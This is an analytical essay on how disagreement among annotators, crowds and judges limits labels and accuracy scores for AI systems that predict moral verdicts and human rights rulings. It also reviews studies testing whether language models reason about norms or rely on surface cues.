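Many labels that researchers use to train and score these systems hide disagreement, as Delphi's answers about abortion did. In a data file, each label is just a word or a number next to a text, whether it came from a court, a crowd or one paid worker.

### Rulings, majorities and single opinions

When the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation, the state has to comply with the judgment, which often means paying the applicant compensation. The ruling creates that duty even if critics are right that the judges misread the Convention, because the Convention gives the judges authority to settle the dispute. The label "violation" therefore records a change in what the parties owe each other, as well as what the judges thought.

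A majority vote has no such effect. All seven voters sided with the Reddit poster who shut the door on the insurance salesperson. If seven others had sided with the salesperson, the label would have flipped, but the different votes would not have given the poster a duty to apologize. Votes don't make an act rude, though they can be evidence that it was, since seven strangers may notice something the poster missed.

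Manners are a partial exception, because they depend on shared expectations. Shutting a door in silence may be rude in a town where nearly everyone takes it as an insult. But the town's expectations are the ones that matter, and strangers voting online may not share them. A crowd that approved of cruelty or betrayal would be mistaken, because the wrongness of these acts doesn't depend on expectations in this way.

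A label from a single annotator records only that person's judgment, and another annotator might have given the opposite answer. Much of Delphi's training data consists of rules of thumb that individual crowdworkers wrote, so predicting such a label means predicting one person's reaction.

### How a Reddit thread becomes a label

Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started r/AmItheAsshole in 2013 to find out whether he had been in the wrong in an argument with female colleagues about the office temperature. By August 2026 the forum had 24.5 million members. Commenters vote by including one of five codes in their reply to a post, and after 18 hours a bot gives the post its official label.

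Accounts differ on how the bot chooses a verdict. WHYY's *What’s fueling the rise of AITA* reports that the comment with the most votes determines the judgment, while *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the bot, describes a tally of the comments. The two methods can produce different verdicts, for example if thirty people write "YTA" but a single "NTA" comment gets the most upvotes.

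The table compares the individual votes that Lourie and colleagues counted in their development set, from 2018 and 2019, with about 42,000 official labels from November 2022 to April 2023.

| Code | Meaning | Share of votes | Share of official labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole (the other party is wrong) | 54.4% | 72% |
| YTA | You're the asshole (the poster is wrong) | 29.8% | 16% |
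| NAH | No assholes here | 8.9% | 5% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | 4.8% | 4% |
| INFO | Not enough information | 2.1% | 2% |

Labels would look more one-sided than votes even if the forum had not become more lenient between the two periods, though it may have. If 60 per cent of voters cleared the poster in each of 100 threads, 40 per cent of all votes would go against the posters, but all 100 labels would read "NTA".

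The top comment appears on average 14.5 minutes after the post, so later readers usually see a popular verdict before they give their own. For this reason, researchers often ignore the official label and count the codes in the comments. The label can then depend on how they count. Suppose that 40 commenters write "YTA", 35 write "NTA" and 25 write "NAH". Lourie and colleagues take the most common code, so they would label the poster as wrong. Researchers who merge the codes into two classes would add the "NTA" and "NAH" votes together and label the poster as not at fault, by 60 votes to 40.

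Merging classes loses detail but makes labels more reliable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 pieces of advice written by language models into the five classes. They agreed on 66 per cent of the pieces, and on 89 per cent when only the narrator's guilt or innocence counted.

### Whose judgments count as the community's

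The forum's users are anonymous, and *SocialGaze* (2024) notes that researchers cannot identify their demographics. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, did find some commenters who had given their age and gender in their own posts. Women wrote 81 per cent of the 126,716 comments in the resulting dataset, and the median birth year among all the identified users was 1998. Users who disclose these details may differ from those who don't, but those identified are clearly not a cross-section of any country.

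The verdict depends slightly on who comments. Hou and colleagues found that commenters of the same gender as the poster were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear the poster, after controlling for the topic, the length of the post and other differences. The gap was 5.4 points when the commenter shared the poster's gender but not that of the other person in the dispute. The cause might be group loyalty, or people might more easily recognise a situation they have been in themselves. Effects of this size would change a label only where the vote was nearly even.

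Moderators also influence who takes part. They banned 30,590 users in the five months that the bot's statistics cover, although the figure doesn't separate spammers from people with unwelcome opinions.

These voters are the right sample for predicting the forum's verdicts, but a poor one for claims about what Americans think, and a worse one for judging a dispute in a Vietnamese family unfamiliar with Reddit. The label "wrong" alone doesn't show which of these uses it can support.

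### Voters who see other votes

A crowd's verdict is better evidence if its members judge independently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a September 2026 study, tested how much a bare summary of other people's moral judgments affects people's own. The researchers chose 135 of the forum's dilemmas, which had drawn 54,827 verdicts in total. They favoured divided threads, and in 105 of the 135 the smaller side had at least 30 per cent of the verdicts.

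The researchers randomly assigned 2,159 participants to four groups. Each participant read two dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence. One group then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them (the "controversy" display), another saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, and a third saw both. The control group picked a topic for the dilemma instead. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again, without having seen any arguments.

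| Information shown | Changed verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, of those who could |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants who saw only the controversy display weakened their judgment 27.3 per cent of the time when it showed they were in the minority, and 7.9 per cent when it showed they were in the majority. When the display also showed how certain each side was, people in the majority weakened their judgment less often if their own side was at least as certain as the other (4.0 per cent of the time, against 11.7 per cent if it was less certain). For people in the minority, relative certainty made no clear difference.

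If Reddit users respond the same way, 500 verdicts in a thread carry less information than 500 independent opinions. The effect on votes is probably smaller than the table suggests, because many people counted as "weakened" kept their verdict but felt less sure of it. The participants also saw percentages instead of a live thread, and the study measured only their immediate response.

The researchers don't claim that the changes were improvements. Like Talat and colleagues, they point out that pooling judgments doesn't by itself show that a moral verdict is correct. The members of a confident majority may have noticed something, or they may all have made the same mistake.

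### The limit that disagreement sets

Suppose that annotators are unanimous on 60 items out of 100 and split 60 to 40 on the other 40. A perfect predictor of the majority view gets every majority label right. If researchers instead compare its answers with those of one randomly chosen annotator per item, it matches all the unanimous items but only 60 per cent of the divided ones:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84

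No system can score above 84 per cent on this test on average unless it has information about which annotator the researchers will pick. A reported score above 90 per cent would suggest leakage or chance.

A system can score above 90 per cent against the majority labels even if fewer than 90 per cent of people, on average, would agree with its answers. Suppose it matches 92 of the 100 majority labels. If its eight mistakes are all on divided items, it agrees with a random annotator 82 per cent of the time. If they are all on unanimous items, it agrees only 76 per cent of the time and has given eight answers that every annotator rejects.

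Such a system would also appear to outperform people. An annotator who gives their own opinion matches the majority label 84 per cent of the time on average, because 40 per cent of annotators are in the minority on each divided item. The system's eight-point lead shows that it is better at predicting the majority label. It is not evidence of better moral judgment, since the annotators weren't trying to predict what others would say.

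Small panels lower the limit further. If the 60 to 40 split describes a large population and the researchers ask five people about each item, most of the five will side with the population's minority on nearly a third of the divided items. A system that always predicted the population's majority view would then score only about 87 per cent.

Lourie and colleagues estimated this kind of limit for their data. They used the recorded votes to infer how opinion on each item divides, then imagined a predictor that knows these divisions but not which people will happen to vote. The table gives average F1 scores on the test sets. The best models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

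| | Stories (five classes) | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined best predictor | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Best model tested | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The model was already close to the limit on the pairs of actions but far below it on the stories, so disagreement explains only part of its failure there. The limit for the stories is low partly because half of them had eight votes or fewer, so which class won depended a good deal on luck.

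Delphi's 92.8 per cent doesn't break any such limit, because it is closer to an approval rate than to a measure of agreement with individual opinions.

### Dissenting judges and disagreeing lawyers

A four-to-three ruling binds the state as firmly as a unanimous one. Disagreement among the judges limits how often a system can match a randomly chosen judge, but it doesn't limit how accurately the system can predict rulings, because each case has only one ruling.

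Even that limit is high at Strasbourg. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes on 17,604 pairs, each made up of a case and an article that the applicant said the state had violated. The judges split on only about 7 per cent of these pairs, and in around 60 per cent of the split votes by seven-judge Chambers, only one judge dissented. So a perfect predictor of the rulings would match a randomly chosen judge at least 97 per cent of the time.

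The split cases were harder for a program too. A version of LEGAL-BERT had an average F1 of 0.69 on unanimous pairs and 0.54 on split ones, though the test set had only 112 split pairs. Training the model on the proportion of judges who voted each way, instead of on the ruling alone, barely improved the match between its probabilities and the votes.

Dissents understate how much lawyers disagree, because two people can reach the same result for different reasons. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcomes of 40 Strasbourg cases and mark the words in the facts that supported their predictions. Over 76 pairs of case and article, the average Cohen's kappa between their markings was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

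Some of this disagreement came from the task. Agreement fell to 0.09 on complaints that the Court's database had omitted, and the lawyers said they needed to know more precisely what the applicant had alleged. The researchers also report, to their surprise, that the two lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes. However, the paper's description of its coding implies that they agreed more when their predictions matched. The study shows that one expert's markings are an unreliable standard for judging whether a program used the right facts, but two lawyers are too few to show how much the profession disagrees.

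### Labels that nobody can check

Some legal labels are wrong about what the court did. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) re-examined a widely used Strasbourg dataset from 2019. Its training set had 3,549 cases labeled "non-violation", but the Court had ruled that there was no violation in only 652 of them. Most of the rest were inadmissible, so the Court had never decided whether the state violated the right. In others the Court had found a violation, but the keyword search used for labeling missed the wording. A 2021 dataset by some of the same researchers had far fewer of these errors.

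Counting an inadmissible case as a loss makes sense for an applicant who wants to know whether they will win, but it is an error for a researcher studying what Article 3 forbids. A case can be inadmissible because the application was late, which is not evidence of how guards treated a prisoner.

Other labels are missing because nobody will ever know the answer. No one can find out whether a defendant who was refused bail would have come back for trial, or how a court would have ruled in a case that settled. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call this label indeterminacy and apply the idea to the two levels of the Strasbourg court. A Chamber usually decides a case, and a few cases then go to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges can reach a different result. No one knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the other cases.

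Researchers can fill the gap in several ways, each resting on an untestable assumption. Hutchinson's case, where the Chamber found no violation by six votes to one, shows how much the choice matters.

| Rule for labeling a Chamber case | Label for Hutchinson's case |
|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | No violation |
| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | 0.14 |
| "Violation" if any judge voted for one | Violation |
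| "No violation" if any judge voted against one | No violation |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Left out |

Hutchinson's case did go to the Grand Chamber, which in 2017 also found no violation, by fourteen votes to three. The rule of siding with a lone dissenter would have given the wrong label here.

Steging and Zbiegień compared nine such methods on fair-trial cases, training on judgments from before 2015 and testing on later ones. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 under the rule that counts any vote for a violation as a violation and 0.02 under the rule that keeps only unanimous cases.

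The labels may not account for all of that range. The programs predicted poorly, with average Matthews correlations between −0.06 and 0.23 on a test set of only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and weak programs can give erratic answers for many reasons.

Whether a Chamber's label is indeterminate also depends on the question being asked. Steging and Zbiegień accept that Chamber rulings bind unless the Grand Chamber overturns them. A final Chamber ruling therefore determines what the state owes the applicant, and it is a guess only if the question is what a higher court would have decided.

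### Predicting how opinion divides

Lourie and colleagues propose that systems predict the whole distribution of judgments, such as "60 per cent blame the poster", instead of one verdict. When an ordinary classifier gives "the poster is wrong" a probability of 50 per cent, this could mean either that people are evenly divided or that they are unanimous but their verdict is uncertain. Their version estimates the probability of each possible division of opinion, so it can assign a high probability to an act being controversial.

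This helped only a little. They scored predictions by cross-entropy, which rises when a system gives a low probability to the votes people actually cast. RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the stories fell from 1.046 to 1.030, while their hypothetical best predictor would score 0.742.

Later language models had trouble with the same task. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, with an average of 32 judgments each, and rewrote them so that a model wouldn't recognise the source. They asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers. The GPT models came closest, but their share still differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when people agreed, but the gap rose to about 34 points when people were almost evenly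 split, because the models kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

A system that always answered "half and half" would beat the models on those divided dilemmas, though it would do badly where people agree. The test may also underrate the models, because asking one model the same question 32 times measures how much its answer varies, not its estimate of how people would vote. A person who is sure that an act is wrong would answer "wrong" all 32 times and might still know that half the country disagrees. Russo and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate the percentage directly. Their remedy, prompting the models with values that people often cite on the topic, improved the match by 64 per cent. Model verdicts on these dilemmas are also unstable. About a quarter changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the story from another point of view.

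Distributions cost more to collect than single verdicts. If 60 per cent of a population condemns an act, a random sample of eight people will typically miss that figure by about 17 points, and a sample of 32 by about 9. Reducing the typical error to 5 points takes nearly a hundred people per item, whereas Lourie and colleagues paid five to judge each pair of actions. Forum votes are free, but collecting more of them from the same young, mostly female commenters gives a more precise estimate only of those commenters' views.

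Publishing the split can affect people's judgments. In the September 2026 experiment, people who learned that they were in the minority often wavered, although nobody had given them a reason to. A distribution also gives equal weight to careful and careless judgments, and it doesn't show why people disagree. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague may be glad to know that opinion is split 60 to 40, but the split doesn't settle whether they should.

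## What accuracy shows about competence with norms

A program that predicted people's answers to mathematics questions with 100 per cent accuracy would reproduce their mistakes, such as assuming that multiplying always makes a number bigger. It would still be bad at mathematics. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Discerning What Matters* to distinguish predicting moral verdicts from reasoning well about morality. The comparison also applies to courts, because a program that predicted every ruling would reproduce the mistaken ones.

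In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing such answers based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a particular occasion.

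The same overview describes a stronger sense of "moral competence", which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. Normative competence requires none of these and covers legal norms as well as moral ones. It has five parts that researchers can test separately.

| Part of competence | How a system could score well without it | A test that would help |
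|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on new cases | By always giving the common label, or by remembering the ruling | Compare it with the majority baseline on rulings newer than its training data |
| Reasons that support the verdict | By reaching the verdict some other way and adding a justification | Grade the reasons separately and check that the verdict follows from them |
| Sensitivity to what matters | By reacting to words such as "steal" | Change one relevant fact, or bury it among irrelevant ones |
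| Indifference to what doesn't matter | By facing only one wording of each case | Reword the case or add irrelevant details |
| Recognition of error | By never having to reconsider a verdict | Leave out a necessary fact, or point out a mistake |

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that existing evaluations of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. These evaluations cover the first row of the table and leave the other rows largely untested.

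### Right verdicts on new cases

Accuracy is direct evidence for this part of competence, as long as the cases are new and the score beats the majority baseline. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recent Strasbourg cases about Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. For each case, the model read the judgment's account of the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average. It then wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation.

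The researchers compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked for an assessment and a decision without explaining how to reach them. The expert prompt set out the Court's four-step test: whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The guide prompt gave the model the Court's guide to Article 10 and told it to work out the steps first.

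The table shows the results for 22 cases, with average ratings out of 5 for how thorough the reasoning was.

| | Accuracy | Thoroughness, rated by law students | Thoroughness, rated by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 0.77 | – | – |
| Plain prompt | 0.82 | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert prompt | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Guide prompt | 0.77 | 4.22 | 4.00 |

The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would get 17 right. GPT-5.4 got 18 right with the plain prompt and 17 with each of the other prompts. Raina and colleagues conclude that its accuracy reflects the more common verdict and not the legal test. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because a model could also get 17 right by identifying some of the non-violations and missing an equal number of violations. But the researchers also list a bias towards "violation" among the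 model's recurring errors.

With only 22 cases, a score of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55 to 90 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that GPT-5.4 can beat the baseline on these cases, but it doesn't rule it out.

The other rival explanation for accuracy is that the model remembers the cases. In early trials, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. They therefore used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025, so it may have seen about half of them. The model also received a list of the precedents that the Court cited in its reasoning, which may hint at the outcome, and the facts came from the final judgment, which also leaks information about the outcome. All of this should have raised the score, so a result this close to the baseline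 is more disappointing.

A score well above the baseline wouldn't show that a program is competent with norms either. It can beat chance without any knowledge of the law by using the judges' surnames at the European Court of Human Rights or party lines at the US Supreme Court.

### Reasons that support the verdict

Three senior law students with extensive training in the Court's case law graded GPT-5.4's assessments under an expert's supervision. They saw the Court's reasoning next to two of the model's assessments, each from a different prompt. For each assessment, they marked whether each of the four steps was present, how thorough that step was compared with the Court's version, and how concise the whole text was. Three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded the assessments by the same rules.

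Students and models both rated the reasoning from the expert prompt highest, followed by the guide prompt and then the plain prompt. But better-rated reasoning didn't come with better predictions. Across 60 graded assessments, thoroughness averaged 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, a correlation of only 0.08. Raina and colleagues therefore warn against using accuracy as a proxy for the quality of reasoning.

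The warning is sensible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. The students' scores were usually within a point of each other, mostly because nearly all the scores were high. After a correction for chance, the students barely agreed on which answers were more thorough (0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Ratings with that much noise would correlate weakly with almost anything. The ranking of the three prompts is more reliable, because all three students arrived at it separately. But the expert prompt described the same steps that the graders had to look for, so it may have scored higher partly because it fit the marking scheme more closely.

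The model graders agreed with each other much more than the students did (0.41), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The models may be biased toward the same kind of answer. A researcher who used only model graders would have seen the models' agreement with each other and trusted the scores too much.

Individual cases are more informative than the averages. *Tergek v. Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction because outside messages could be hidden among large numbers of loose pages, and prison staff couldn't reasonably check every page. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. With the expert prompt, it also wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. An unlawful interference violates Article 10 whatever its aim, so the model should have found a violation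 at that step instead of continuing to the next one.

The model also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's decision that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned. The Strasbourg judges knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the lawfulness of the interference. GPT-5.4 didn't have those submissions, which excuses its wrong finding on lawfulness but not its failure to draw the consequences of that finding.

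A written justification may also have little to do with how a model reached its verdict. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (fragments of text) of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI doesn't release this reasoning, so the graders saw only the finished assessment. Haas and colleagues call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains it, a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

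### Sensitivity to what matters

People who write test cases often pick out the relevant features for the system. Kilov and colleagues describe how these writers keep only the details that matter, choose verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that makes the dilemma explicit. A program that reacts to loaded verbs can then score well without identifying what is at stake.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with 12 scenarios each. Six language models and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions: which features of the situation matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what the overall verdict should be, and what else one would need to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each question.

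The scenarios in the first experiment came from published datasets. Four of the six models were significantly better than people at identifying the morally important features, and none was worse. The researchers estimated that the best model, GPT-4o, would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with a human answer.

The second experiment used unpublished scenarios with irrelevant details and without the loaded language. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than people at noticing the important facts, while the other three did about as well as people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with a human answer on this measure. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear verdict, so the main weakness was in noticing the important facts.

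This suggests that standard scenarios overstate the models' competence, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The assessors were mostly North American in the first experiment and British in the second. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give. The second experiment added answers by professional philosophers, which did no better than the lay answers. Either philosophers have no advantage with everyday problems, or the assessors, who weren't philosophers, failed to recognize one.

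The models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and tests on newer ones give a more favourable picture. Scale AI's *MoReBench* grades models' reasoning and conclusions on 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a checklist for each dilemma, and strong models' free-form answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves some points out. Lazar also worked on the more pessimistic study with Kilov.

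Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. The checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they used language models to reword these points more generally, the average score for the original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

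This is good evidence that the models can identify the kinds of consideration that bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can pick out the ones that decide it. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points with its checklists, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored 54 per cent against Gemini's 72. The checklist task therefore hardly separates weak models from strong ones, perhaps because a long list of general points is likely to include many of the philosophers' points. Most of the points that only the models made were about method, such as distinguishing facts from assumptions, while the philosophers said more about the effects on particular careers and institutions. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

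A more direct test changes one fact and checks whether the verdict changes with it. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The UAB Reporter uses these examples to explain a proposal by Haas and colleagues that every test question come with a range of relevant and irrelevant details that researchers can swap in and out.

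### Indifference to what doesn't matter

A dataset with one wording per case can't show whether a verdict depends on the wording. Even with two wordings, accuracy alone may not show it. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent accuracy, and gets 90 per cent again after someone rewords them. It could have made the same ten mistakes both times, or ten different ones, which would mean it changed its verdict on twenty questions.

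Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral test cases. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). The researchers left out serious events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties. They measured how much the stories changed the probability a model assigned to each answer. They tested three small open models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1.

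| Test cases | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Clear choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run | Up to 30 points away from the right choice |
| Hard choices, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide | 10 to 21 points, depending on the model |
| Everyday acts from Delphi's Norm Bank | 6 to 48 points |
| Reddit dilemmas | Up to 28 points |

Unpleasant stories generally had the strongest effect, but their mood explains only part of that effect on the clear choices. They lowered the probability of the right choice by up to 30 points compared with no story, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral story, so most of the largest drop came from adding any story. Mood mattered more for the Norm Bank acts. The small model Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

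Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that context. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the one model tested, Qwen3-4B. In one case about a roommate, the model reasoned that "maybe the user is in a bad mood", which is relevant to what the user will do but not to what the user should do.

The largest shifts were in small models, and GPT-4.1 shifted less throughout. Shaw and colleagues say they don't know how far the results apply to more powerful systems. A shift in probability also doesn't always change the verdict, since a model whose confidence falls from 95 to 75 per cent still gives the same answer.

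Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested larger models on Reddit dilemmas and counted how many verdicts changed. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had another model rewrite each one in 11 ways that kept the basic conflict. On a smaller sample, they also varied how they asked for the verdict. The table gives the average for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
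|---|---|
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A line that presents someone in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The instructions, removed so that the model saw only the story | 55.0% |

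Models also gave inconsistent verdicts over three identical runs, on between 4 and 13 per cent of the dilemmas, depending on the model. The researchers therefore treat the effect of trivial edits as mostly noise. That is reasonable for the average, but trivial edits changed 7.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while it was inconsistent over identical runs on only 3.9 per cent of dilemmas.

The changes in verdict were often important, since 58 per cent of those that occurred when the researchers altered the story affected whether the narrator was to blame. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and those that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable.

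One narrator questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and he asked whether he had been wrong to do so. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three switched to blaming him.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. A narrator's confidence is slight evidence of how he behaved, and telling a story in the third person can make an act seem more or less deliberate. People might react the same way, so the figures don't show that models are less stable than people. But these reasons don't justify changes caused by different instructions, which add nothing to the story. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)"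 affected models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models don't hold up.

### Recognition of error

Accuracy shows almost nothing about whether a system can recognise its mistakes, because only its verdicts are scored. It can even penalise that ability. One Strasbourg dataset labelled thousands of inadmissible cases "non-violation", so a system that detected the error and did not repeat it would have scored lower.

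Retraining a program on new rulings doesn't give it this ability either. If a court overrules an earlier decision, the retrained program's predictions will change to match. But a competent lawyer might have been able to explain what was wrong with the earlier decision while it was still in force.

Avoiding error partly depends on noticing when there isn't enough information for a verdict. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what other information was needed, but worse than them at finding the important facts in the information it already had. Tests that require a verdict don't reveal this skill. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, 21 per cent of the replies contained no verdict, compared with 2 per cent or less when the models were told to choose one.

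Holding back isn't always a sign of good judgment, though, and the models may have been avoiding an awkward answer. Without instructions, the share of replies that blamed the narrator also fell, from 38 to 9 per cent, and many replies offered reassurance and practical advice.

The same researchers examined nearly 10,000 texts in which three models reasoned before answering. In 46 per cent, the model checked its conclusion against the facts or considered an alternative. When models did this under all three ways of asking, their verdicts agreed 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when they never did. Difficult dilemmas would lead to both checking and disagreement, so the first probably doesn't cause the second. The pattern suggests that the models can detect difficulty but not resolve it.

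These dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the revised verdicts were better. A better test would give a system its own wrong verdict together with the fact it had overlooked. It would also have to include bad objections to correct verdicts, because otherwise a system that changes its verdict after every objection would seem good at correcting itself.

### What happens inside the models

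Researchers can also look for surface cues by studying which parts of a model produce its verdict. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases describing something better and something worse, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence, and some described things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

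The models completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "right" and "wrong". A model component that changes this answer might be responding to the moral content, to the difference between good and bad in general, or just to the word "morally".

The researchers first studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To measure what a head contributes, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with the output it gave for the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. They had already used an older set of pairs to find the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers.

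On the new pairs, these heads were not specific to morality. Their share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally", and 0.90 when it didn't). Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other norms. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the heads had just as large an effect for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question, so they seem to help separate good from bad in general.

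Features are patterns that a second program extracts from a model's internal activity. Some had seemed to represent moral content, but they mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase, and nearly inactive for a moral phrase without the word.

The result for features is a reason not to take a "moral" feature for moral understanding. It doesn't show that the models lack moral content, because the extracted features captured little of the difference between the better and worse phrases. The result for attention heads is harder to interpret. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a separate faculty for morality or judge theft, rudeness and recklessness with the same general capacity. If people can judge these competently with a general capacity, a model can also be competent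 without separate machinery for morality.

The models could tell one kind of norm from another, so sharing need not be a problem. When they completed phrases ending in "is a matter of", their preferred category matched the human raters' choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This ability had only a small influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models, disrupting it weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and had less effect, or none, on other verdicts.

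The models were also somewhat sensitive to who gets hurt. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of actions that differed in this respect, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening one's own. The models judged the harm to others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. All of these results come from fairly small models completing short phrases, and the largest systems may be organised differently.

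### The case for taking accuracy seriously

Each rival explanation of a high score has limits. Base rates can't explain a high score on a balanced test set, and memory can't explain success on rulings newer than the training data. A cue such as the word "steal" stops working once the cases include a runner who steals second base. A system that still succeeds must be combining many cues in the right way, and at some point it becomes hard to distinguish using cues that sort cases as the norm does from grasping the norm. In a modest example, Delphi changed its verdict on speaking loudly in a library when the library was on fire.

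Even the small models that Liga and colleagues studied did well on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. For a typical model, a randomly chosen acceptable act scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one about nine times in ten. The scenarios are uncontroversial and have been public for years, so some of the success may come from obvious wording or memorization. A high score is stronger evidence of competence when the cases are more varied. A hundred cases from ten sources could be a harder test than a thousand from one source, which may all allow the same shortcut.

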